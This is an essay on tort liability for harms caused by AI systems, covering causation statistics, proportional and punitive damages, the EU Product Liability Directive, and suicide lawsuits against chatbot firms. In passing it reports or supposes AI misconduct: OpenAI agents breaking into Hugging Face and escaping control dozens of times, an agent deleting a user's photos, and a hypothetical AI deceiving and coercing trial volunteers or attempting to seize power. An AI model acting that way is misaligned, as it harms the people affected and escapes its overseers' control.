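The main difficulty in the Hugging Face break-in was the evidence. Once OpenAI identified the agents as its own, nobody could sensibly argue that the break-in would have happened without them or that a criminal had directed them. When a criminal uses a commercial model to attack a company, the difficulties include the evidence, whether the attack would have happened without the model, and the criminal's role in causing the harm.

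### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Suppose 1,000 criminals each try to break into a different company's network. Without AI, 2 per cent would succeed, which makes 20 break-ins. With a certain model's help, 3 per cent succeed, which makes 30. The model accounts for 10 of the 30, but nobody can tell which 10. For each victim, the chance that the model made the difference is

(3% − 2%) ÷ 3% = 1/3

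A plaintiff in an American civil court wins only if her claim is more likely than not to be true. On these figures all 30 victims would lose, although the model raised the risk by half and 10 of them would have escaped harm without it. Statistics alone would be enough only if the model more than doubled the criminals' success rate, to above 4 per cent.

Past that point, the developer pays too much. If the model raised the success rate to 5 per cent, it would account for 30 of 50 break-ins, or 60 per cent. All 50 victims could win, and the developer would pay for 20 break-ins that would have happened anyway. The table assumes that each break-in costs its victim $3 million.

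| Success rate with the model | Harm the model caused | Damages if victims must show "more likely than not" | Damages in proportion to probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 × $3m = $30m | $0 | 30 × $1m = $30m |
| 5% | 30 × $3m = $90m | 50 × $3m = $150m | 50 × $1.8m = $90m |

One third is a minimum, because the calculation assumes that the model never hindered anyone. If its bad advice caused 5 of the original 20 criminals to fail, it must have helped 15 others to succeed. The chance that a given criminal succeeded because of the model then rises to exactly one half, which is still just short of what the court requires.

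Evidence about a particular break-in can matter much more than the averages. The logs might show that the criminal had been stuck for weeks and got in only an hour after the model corrected his code. A jury could then reasonably put the probability far above one third. If he had only asked the model to fix the spelling in his ransom note, the probability would be close to zero.

The answer also depends on what the court compares the model with. If training it counts as an abnormally dangerous activity, the court compares it with a world in which the developer never built it. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the developer's carelessness made the difference. Suppose a careful developer would have added a safeguard that cut the success rate from 3 to 2.8 per cent. The chance that leaving it out mattered in a given break-in is (3 − 2.8) ÷ 3, or only 1 in 15.

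The developer may also argue that the criminal would have used a competitor's model instead, with the same result. If every developer could rely on this excuse, none would pay for the ten additional break-ins. Courts therefore have a good reason to ignore competing models that the criminal did not use.

### Proportional damages, presumptions and market shares

Awarding damages in proportion to the probability that the AI system caused the harm would correct both errors in the table. American courts already do something similar in medical cases. In 1983 Washington's Supreme Court allowed a suit over a late cancer diagnosis that had cut a man's chance of survival from 39 to 25 per cent, even though he would probably have died anyway. Courts in many states now award a share of the full damages that reflects the lost chance.

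Proportional damages give the developer the right incentive, but no victim receives the correct amount. The 10 companies that would not have been broken into without the model recover only a third of their losses, and the other 20 receive money for break-ins the model did not cause. The method also depends on an estimate of what share of criminals would have succeeded unaided, which experts will dispute. If the developer's expert persuades the court that the share is 2.5 per cent, damages fall from $30 million to $15 million.

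A presumption makes the court assume a fact until the other side disproves it. In a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet hit their companion in the eye. He could not show who had fired it, so the court made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so both were liable. Such a presumption suits cases where the developer has the logs and the victim does not. It would not help the 30 companies if everybody accepted the 2 and 3 per cent figures, because the developer could use those figures to rebut the presumption.

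Market-share liability lets a victim sue when she knows what kind of product harmed her but not who made it. Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and decades later she could not find out whose pills her mother had bought. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

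Under market-share liability, if one of three models had written the code for a $10 million attack, and they held 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market, their developers would pay $5 million, $3 million and $2 million. The rule suits AI poorly because some models are much easier to misuse than others, whereas drug companies all made DES to the same formula. A developer with excellent safeguards would pay as much for each percentage point of market share as one with none. In the Hugging Face incident, the rule would have made OpenAI's competitors pay for what OpenAI's agents did, even though OpenAI's own records could show who was responsible.

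Of the three remedies, only proportional damages would make the developer in the example pay for the harm its model caused. Proportional damages are most practical for kinds of misuse where someone has measured how much a model helps.

### When somebody else does the damage

When one person's carelessness allowed another to commit a deliberate crime, courts once tended to hold only the criminal liable. American courts now usually ask whether the crime was foreseeable, and in particular whether the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who knows about break-ins and leaves the front door unsecured may be liable to a tenant whom an intruder attacks. In 1975 California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station after a teenager, racing across Los Angeles to reach a disc jockey for the station's contest, forced another driver off the road.

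Dean Ball argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2025 that AI developers should be protected from liability for their users' misuse. He expects AI to underlie much of the economy, as railways, telephone networks, electricity and the internet do. Companies that supply those technologies are liable for their own misconduct, but American law has eliminated or severely limited their liability for what their customers do. Ball thinks that if Anthropic's models were doing work in nearly every industry, no company could bear the risk of everything customers did with them.

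Ball gives the example of a start-up that builds a sales agent on a frontier model. A struggling company buys the agent and tells it to be more aggressive, and the agent defames competitors in a few of its many thousands of conversations. Everyone agrees that the competitors have a claim, but it is unclear against whom. Ball expects them to go after the model's developer because it has the most money, whether or not it was the most at fault. Investors who fund lawsuits in return for a share of the damages can keep such a case going for years.

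Ball also doubts that a jury would judge the developer fairly. The plaintiff's lawyer would ask whether the company could predict what its model would write, whether it understood how the model worked, and whether it had published a document about the dangers. Honest answers would make almost any harm look foreseeable. The jury would see the injured person in court but not the many people who had each benefited a little. If the plaintiff won, the judge's opinion would become a rule for the whole industry, although no elected official had voted for it.

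In his comparison with electricity, he overlooks how much control some developers have. A power company does not know that a burglar has plugged in a drill, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can monitor conversations, train the model to refuse, and close the user's account. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend had sued, alleging that he had used ChatGPT to harass her. A comparable order to a power company would not have helped her much. The order against OpenAI was temporary and did not decide whether the company owed her anything.

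Courts can also distinguish a supplier that did something wrong from one whose customers misused its product. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided the Islamic State, which had used the same services as everyone else. Legislatures can address Ball's worry about unelected judges by overruling them, as Congress did in 2005 when it shielded gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns.

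These replies do not answer the objection that litigation is expensive for a developer even when it wins. But they do suggest that a blanket exemption goes too far, because the companies best able to make models harder to misuse would lose the incentive to do so. Ball himself would hold a developer liable for its own conduct. He thought xAI should pay if a model it was testing escaped and began to scam people on the internet, and OpenAI's agents later did something similar.

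### A chatbot, an agent and an open-weight model

The disagreement is about what counts as the developer's own conduct, and the answer differs between products. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly convinced him that she was spying on him. Both estates have sued OpenAI. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reported that a federal judge let his estate's suit proceed alongside hers in a state court in April 2026. The judge reasoned that encouraging a user to harm others and encouraging him to harm himself may raise different questions, and did not rule on what caused either death.

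Soelberg's crime was deliberate, but "misuse" describes it poorly, because the estates claim that ChatGPT fed his delusions, not that he used it as a weapon. The developer had more influence over how the chatbot responded to him than anybody except Soelberg. The difficult question is whether he would have killed his mother anyway, since he had a history of alcohol abuse and, on his own estate's account, was more than ready to believe what the chatbot told him.

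With an autonomous agent, there may be no deliberate human act to break the chain of causation. Nobody in Ball's example wanted the sales agent to defame anyone. Dickinson Wright explains that the American Law Institute's restatement on agency treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, which suggests that the company that deployed the agent is responsible. This makes sense when the company's managers asked the agent to be aggressive. When an agent breaks into a system that nobody asked it to touch, the developer's training is a more likely explanation than the customer's instructions, so Ball's case for an exemption is weak.

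His case is strongest for an open-weight model. The developer cannot read users' conversations or close their accounts, and users can train the safeguards out, so in this respect the model is quite like electricity. But the developer chose to release the model knowing that it could not take it back, and a court could treat a careless release as the developer's own conduct. The victim would then have to show, without any logs from the developer, which model the criminal had used and that the criminal could not have done as well with another free one. Few victims will manage this, so liability is likely to have less effect on open-weight developers than on any others.

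### The EU Product Liability Directive

In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, but Germany and many other European countries traditionally have no such general right. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, creates such a right for people harmed by defective products. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones.

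The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the supplier's servers, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Its preamble, in the text sent for adoption as the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

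Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to tidy her laptop, and it deletes ten years of family photographs. She would proceed as follows:

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as her instruction and the empty folder.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. The developer may have to compile new documents from its records. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can take steps to protect trade secrets.
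3. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also presumes a defect if the agent obviously malfunctioned, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
4. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
5. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions. If it fails, it pays for the recovery or restoration of the photographs. If she can retrieve them at no cost from a backup, she may have no financial loss to claim.

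A further presumption covers claimants who still face excessive difficulties after disclosure, for example because they would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. They need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The directive does not define "likely", though the preamble contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national courts often demand. It is therefore unclear whether the one-third chance in the break-in example would be enough. Even if it were, the developer could use the same figures to rebut the presumption.

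The directive departs from Ball's position on third parties. If a defective product and a criminal together cause the damage, the criminal's part does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw in the product. If a criminal instead uses a working model as a tool, the claimant would have to persuade the court that helping the criminal makes the model defective. The answer would depend on how reliably the public is entitled to expect a model to refuse such requests.

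A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. A developer that knows its model can be tricked but does not know how to prevent it could not rely on this defence, because it has already discovered the defect. Weil argues that in an American negligence case, by contrast, the lack of a known precaution would help the developer.

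### Whether a hacked company could claim

A company in Hugging Face's position would get nothing under the directive, because only natural persons can claim. If AI agents wiped the servers of a French photo-storage company, the company could not claim for the servers or its lost revenue. A customer who lost his own wedding pictures could claim for the destroyed data, but a professional photographer who stored clients' pictures there could not, because he used the data for work. If the agents only copied the pictures, no one could claim, because the directive does not cover leaks or purely financial losses.

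Even the customer's claim would fail if the agents ran on an unreleased research model like OpenAI's. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means its first commercial use within the EU, so a laboratory test in California would probably not qualify. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that software sold purely between businesses is also largely outside the directive.

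The hacked company can still sue for negligence under national law. It would have to do so without the directive's disclosure rules or presumptions.

### National laws and the abandoned directive

Germany published its version of the directive on 27 October 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), the German parliament went further than the government's draft by letting courts order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and safety authorities. A person suing the firm that sold her an AI agent could therefore seek logs from the developer of the underlying model. A court can also have an expert examine source code or training data and let only the opposing side's lawyers see the results.

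In Germany, however, a third party may refuse to disclose its own trade secrets, and its refusal does not create a presumption that the product was defective, so the claimant may do better to sue the developer directly.

Italy's Legislative Decree 160, in force since 30 September 2026, goes beyond product liability. According to Mondaq, it helps anyone harmed by an AI system, which would appear to include companies. A court can order either side or a third party to produce logs, technical documents and records of human oversight. If a party to the case withholds documents that the EU's AI Act requires, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If the harm resulted from a breach of that act, the court presumes causation unless the defendant disproves it.

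The decree helps claimants prove a case but creates no new strict liability, so a hacked Italian company would still need an ordinary ground for its claim, such as negligence. A third party that refuses to produce evidence faces a penalty of at most €10,000, which would hardly deter a frontier developer.

In the UK, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed on 8 October 2026 to bring software and AI under strict product liability. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and Legal 500 expects a final report in late 2027. The government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

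In 2022, the European Commission proposed an EU-wide AI Liability Directive that was closer to the Italian decree. It would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including claims by companies. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

The European Parliament debated whether to revive it on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would blame the manufacturer. She asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was enough and that some of it had not yet taken effect.

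The dispute does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) that Axel Voss, a centre-right German politician, was among those who saw gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has repeatedly argued that the AI Act can deal with autonomous agents.

Van Sparrentak's charger is a poor example, because the Product Liability Directive will already cover an AI product that injures someone at home. Her demand about testing is better founded. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act, but the fine does not compensate a company whose servers were damaged by the developer's agents. That company is the main party a revived directive could help, if the directive covered models under test.

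### Garcia and Raine

The two best-known American cases concern teenagers who killed themselves. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Tech Policy Press. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which allegedly supplied technology and computing power.

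In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of the case to proceed. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would entitle her to a remedy. Conway made several rulings on that basis:

- The app was a product so far as Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not so far as she complained about the ideas it expressed.
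- She was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.
- The defendants owed a duty of care because they had released a product that created a foreseeable risk, which they were in a position to control.
- Google could be liable for supplying a component and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies. Unlike Twitter's services in the *Taamneh* case, Google's were allegedly tailored to one customer's needs.

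The ruling on the duty of care is hard to reconcile with Ball's proposed exemption, because the duty rests on foreseeing and controlling a risk rather than on who performed the final act. The ruling on Google extends possible liability to a company that did not run the service. However, Conway dismissed both the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress and the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025).

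Garcia never had to prove that the chatbot caused her son's death, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Google and Character.AI also agreed to settle several other families' lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

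The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI could block conversations about self-harm, as it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. They can therefore compare what happened with a specific safer design.

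OpenAI disputes causation. It answered in November that Raine had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). His earlier thoughts make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but the court would still have to ask how much the conversations added to the risk. The directions to seek help bear more on whether the product was defective. OpenAI could argue that they show a working safeguard, while his parents could argue that the system repeatedly detected the danger and still continued the conversation.

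In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI from California's state courts, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represents the Raines, announced three further suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A trial in any of these cases could produce the finding on causation that the Garcia settlement avoided. If OpenAI settles them too, later plaintiffs will have to argue causation from the beginning.

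### Contracts that pass responsibility to customers

A victim who proves causation may still collect from a company that could have done little to prevent the harm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a wrong answer its website chatbot gave a passenger, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity. A business that bought a chatbot under the "solely responsible" terms that Dickinson Wright describes would be unlikely to recover the damages from the developer.

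Such terms are reasonable for risks that the customer controls. A company that gives an agent a payroll system password that the agent doesn't need should bear the consequences. But the terms work badly for risks that only the developer can reduce. Suppose the developer could spend $1 million on training that prevents $6 million in expected harm. If the victims sue the customers, and the customers can't recover from the developer, the developer saves $1 million by skipping the training.

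The market is unlikely to correct this when the customer is a small business. Customers who bore the risk would pay less for a model they knew was dangerous, so a developer that skipped the training would lose revenue. But a small business is unlikely to know how dangerous each model is when the developers themselves are often unsure. It is also in a poor position to negotiate with one of a handful of suppliers.

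The Product Liability Directive prevents companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. If a defective AI model makes a larger product defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either manufacturer. The directive mostly leaves national law to decide how the two companies then divide the bill, so a contract may still leave all of it with the company that bought the model. Where no rule like the directive's exists and the victim can establish a claim only against that company, she can recover no more than the company and its insurer can pay.

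## Harms larger than the developer can pay for

A developer with $2 billion in assets cannot pay $10 billion in damages, however clearly a court finds it liable. It loses its $2 billion and the victims go without the rest. The shortfall also changes what the developer does before any accident. In the example used for the Hand formula, a $5 million precaution removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion harm, so it saves society an expected $10 million. The developer can lose only what it has, so the precaution saves it

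$2 billion ÷ 1,000 = $2 million

and it comes out $3 million ahead by leaving the precaution out. Only a developer with more than $5 billion to lose would buy it.

Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a firm that cannot pay for the harm it might do takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity. In the earlier example of a model with a remaining 2-in-1,000 chance of the same harm, strict liability led the developer to do $8 million of research before release. A developer with $2 billion in assets expects to make $11 million by releasing the model at once ($15 million less $4 million in expected damages) and $6 million by doing the research first. It therefore releases the model at once, as it would under negligence.

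Weil points out that once a disaster causes more harm than a company's assets can cover, the company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster is ten times worse.

### What developers could pay

Large developers have far more than $2 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported net income of about $100 billion for 2024 and shareholders' equity of about $325 billion at year-end. Big American technology companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Victims could not collect all of this wealth. Much of the value of a younger developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic lies in the profits that investors expect from its models, and those expectations would collapse if one of the models caused a disaster.

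The possible losses vary even more than the assets. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, a Russian malware attack in 2017, at $10 billion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, a figure mentioned in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The table uses this figure for the two rows about deaths, although courts usually award less.

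| Loss | Approximate size | Share a $2 billion developer could pay | Share Alphabet's 2024 equity would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another NotPetya | $10 billion | 20% | All |
| 10,000 deaths | $100 billion | 2% | All |
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | 0.02% | 3% |
| Another COVID-19, U.S. losses only | $16 trillion | 0.01% | 2% |

Insurance would do little to close the larger gaps between the harm a developer causes and what it can pay. Weil told AXRP that liability policies tend to max out at around $10 billion, enough to cover about 1,000 deaths.

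### The RAND study

American law already exposes developers to claims large enough to bankrupt them. The fullest account is *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a study by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) for the research institute RAND. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, also co-wrote the *Lawfare* article that ranks tort law behind regulation.

The study found that developers owe a duty of reasonable care even if no legislature passes a rule about AI. If a disaster affected many states, the developer would face suits under many versions of tort law, often before lay juries applying standards as broad as "reasonable care". Courts might well disagree about whether a developer is liable for misuse by third parties, since some require the misuse to have been especially foreseeable. A plaintiff could cite the public debate about AI's dangers as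 evidence that it was foreseeable, and the developer could answer that nothing similar had happened before.

Bankruptcy is a serious threat that gives developers a reason to test their models for dangerous capabilities and protect them from theft. But the threat is the same whether the harm is $1 trillion or $10 trillion. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey acknowledge that liability limited by a company's total assets may not make the company careful enough. They suggest that legislators could clarify the liability rules or set minimum safety requirements for the kinds of development that most endanger the public.

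### Negligence when bankruptcy is likely

Ramakrishnan has since argued that the judgment-proof problem is a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. A catastrophe bankrupts the developer under strict liability however careful it was, while under negligence a careful developer has some chance of persuading a jury and keeping its assets. He gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion in damage and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

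| Safety programme | Chance of the harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic, for $10m | 1% | $10m + $50m = $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced, for $50m | 0.5% | $50m + $25m = $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive, for $200m | 0.1% | $200m + $5m = $205m | $400m |

Strict liability makes the basic programme the cheapest choice for the developer. Under negligence, if courts treated anything less than the advanced programme as careless, the developer could buy that programme for $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster. This is better than the basic programme's expected cost of $60 million, so negligence would halve the risk. The comprehensive programme is best for society, but if courts required it, the developer would not spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. It would buy the basic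 programme and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes, but on his figures the incentive is large enough only for the advanced one.

Even this improvement depends on how courts treat causation. The advanced programme would prevent half of the disasters that the basic one allows. If courts could identify those disasters and held the developer liable only for them, its expected cost with the basic programme would fall to $35 million and it would not upgrade.

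Ramakrishnan also argues that a company's chief lawyer has more influence under negligence, because the lawyer can tell the company's leaders that better testing might save it after a disaster. Under strict liability the lawyer can't make that argument, and the decision about testing falls to businesspeople and programmers, who may worry less about risk.

### Weil's punitive damages

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes awarding punitive damages after near misses to address harms that no developer could pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends punitive damages for uninsurable risks, but Weil is a fellow there, so this is not independent support.

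Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, but it could not have been sure that a failure would be so limited. Weil would have the jury compensate the patients for their illness and add a sum for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

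Suppose that deploying the system carried a 10 per cent chance of a $100 million harm like this one, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The punitive damages then follow in three steps:

1. The expected harm that victims could collect for is 10% × $100 million = $10 million.
2. The expected harm that nobody could collect for is $10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion.
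3. The developer will face a suit over the smaller harm only one time in ten, so each time it must pay $1 billion ÷ 10% = $10 billion in punitive damages.

Before deployment, the developer now expects to pay $1 billion in punitive damages and $10 million in compensation, which together equal the harm it expects to cause. If it halves the chance of the catastrophe, the punitive award falls to $5 billion and its expected payment falls by $500 million. Without punitive damages, a developer with $2 billion in assets would expect to save only $100,000 by doing so.

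The division in the third step resembles a rule that the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell proposed in *Punitive Damages* (1998). They argued that a firm that sometimes escapes liability should pay the harm divided by the probability of having to pay. If only one victim in four wins a suit, the firm should pay that victim four times the harm, one part as compensation and three as punitive damages. Judges would be much harder to persuade of Weil's proposal, because it would make the firm pay for a catastrophe that did not happen, while the punitive damages under Polinsky and Shavell's rule are for injuries that other people actually suffered.

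To divide the award among plaintiffs, Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* offers a formula:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages, N is the expected harm that nobody could collect for, CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the deployment. The last fraction, EP/EA, adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this value across all compensable injuries.

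For a typical patient with a $1 million injury, the formula gives $1 billion × ($1 million ÷ $10 million), or $100 million. A hundred such patients would together receive the full $10 billion. That would be a very large windfall, and Weil suggests some of the money might go to someone other than the plaintiffs.

Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he later says that a jury could simply estimate how much harm the system has actually done. The formula deters properly only if CT is expected harm. In the example, using actual harm would replace $10 million with $100 million and reduce the whole award to $1 billion. The developer would pay that only one time in ten, so it would expect to pay $100 million for a risk worth $1 billion.

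### Catastrophes without warnings

The award has to be larger when the smaller harm is less likely. If that harm had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening instead of 1 in 10, each award would have to be $1 trillion, which no company could pay.

Weil argues that the rule could work without many smaller harms occurring. If a legislature adopts it in advance, he says, developers need only expect that such harms are likely, and they may then be so careful that no court ever makes an award. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answered that a system running a clinical trial might care only about finishing it and not mind getting caught afterwards. Another might try to seize power and fail. He would rely on other policies to address catastrophes that come without near misses.

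The premise is much more plausible for some dangers than for others. OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times, which suggests that AI agents that escape from tests leave plenty of warnings. But a terrorist who uses a model to design a virus may hurt nobody until he releases it, so the proposal would do little to prevent the resulting pandemic.

### Developers that suppress the warnings

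A developer could also reduce its punitive damages by preventing the smaller harms without making the catastrophe less likely. After the clinical trial, for example, it might train the system never to deceive patients without fixing whatever made it willing to deceive people in general. Weil told AXRP that this worries him.

Weil replies that such a fix does not reduce the developer's expected payment under the formula. If the developer cuts the chance of the smaller harm from 10 to 1 per cent and leaves the catastrophe as likely as before, CT falls to a tenth. The award rises from $10 billion to $100 billion, so the expected payment is still $1 billion. The developer saves money only by reducing N or, as Weil acknowledges, by eliminating the smaller harms altogether.

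The reply works only if the developer can pay the larger award. The table shows what different developers would expect to pay in punitive damages, excluding compensation.

| Chance of the smaller harm | Award under the formula | Expected payment if the developer could pay any award | With Alphabet's $325 billion | With $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |
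| 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $20 million |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $325 million | $2 million |

Alphabet would gain nothing from suppressing warnings unless it reduced the chance of one to below about 0.3 per cent. The smaller developer would gain $180 million by reducing its chance of a warning from 10 to 1 per cent, while the public would be no safer from the catastrophe. The proposal still improves on ordinary damages for this developer as long as warnings remain common, because the expected payment of $200 million is a thousand times the $200,000 it would otherwise expect to lose in the catastrophe.

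In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, the economists Chen and Hua reach a related conclusion by modelling products such as self-driving cars, which can cause both ordinary accidents and an extreme harm too large for full liability. In their model, making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can stop them from giving the AI too much autonomy. It can also produce the right balance of research when that research makes the product safer in general. When the research reduces only the extreme risk, higher damages cannot fully correct companies' incentives, and Chen and Hua find that rules limiting this risk directly can do better. Weil's formula is meant to reward such research by lowering N, but a jury would have to recognise that the research had worked.

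### Estimating the risk in court

Weil proposes that experts estimate N from tests of the model. For each way the system could cause a catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that it was capable of doing so and the chance that it would do so if capable. If both were 1 per cent, the combined chance would be 1 in 10,000, and a $10 trillion catastrophe would add $1 billion to N. The total would be a minimum, since the experts might have missed some routes to catastrophe. The jury would have to assess the risk as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have at the time of deployment.

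No one can check such an estimate against experience. In the example, the award would be $1 billion if the jury believed an expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, and $100 billion if it believed one who put it at 1 in 1,000. Weil answers that juries don't need to be accurate, because developers respond to what they expect to pay, and errors in both directions cancel out as long as juries are not biased.

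Errors in jury awards do not cancel out when the developer's assets limit what it can pay. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion. The awards average $10 billion, but a developer with $10 billion in assets would pay an average of $5.5 billion, because it could pay only $10 billion of the larger award.

Weil's other answer is that writing safety rules takes even more knowledge, because regulators must understand both the size of the danger and what to do about it. This is true of a complete set of rules. But an agency that knows of a $5 million precaution against a $10 trillion catastrophe can require it without knowing whether it lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, because it is worth the money either way.

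The estimates would also depend on tests that developers have a reason to avoid, because plaintiffs can use the results against them. According to Ramakrishnan, such results can already lead to punitive damages, and Weil's proposal would make those damages larger.

American law also undervalues deaths. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost when somebody died, but no one can sue for what the victim's life was worth to the victim. Under a literal reading of this rule, a quick and painless extinction of humanity would produce no damages, because no relatives would survive to sue. Weil doubts that courts would reach that result. He proposes that legislatures add the value of the victim's own life to wrongful-death damages, based on a figure like the $10 million that regulators use.

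### The limits on punitive damages

Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil would abolish this requirement, because even a careful developer can create a risk of harm too large for it to pay for. He told AXRP that courts are unlikely to agree, having ignored Polinsky and Shavell's work on punitive damages for decades. State legislatures could change the rule, but he admits that when they change liability law, they almost always limit liability. The requirement may be easier to meet in some cases. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer who defended the release of a dangerous model by saying that nobody knew how to make it safer would be inviting punitive damages.

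A statute would still have to satisfy the Due Process Clause of the U.S. Constitution, which the Supreme Court interprets as forbidding grossly excessive punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court rejected $2 million in punitive damages for a man who had lost $4,000 by unknowingly buying a repainted car. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It set no fixed limit, but said that few awards would be constitutional if the ratio of punitive damages to compensation exceeded single digits. It added that when compensation is substantial, the Constitution might allow a ratio of no more than one to one.

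In the example, punitive damages are $10 billion and compensation is $100 million, a ratio of 100 to 1. At a ratio of 9 to 1, punitive damages would be $900 million, and the developer would expect to pay $90 million for a risk valued at $1 billion. At 1 to 1, it would expect to pay $10 million.

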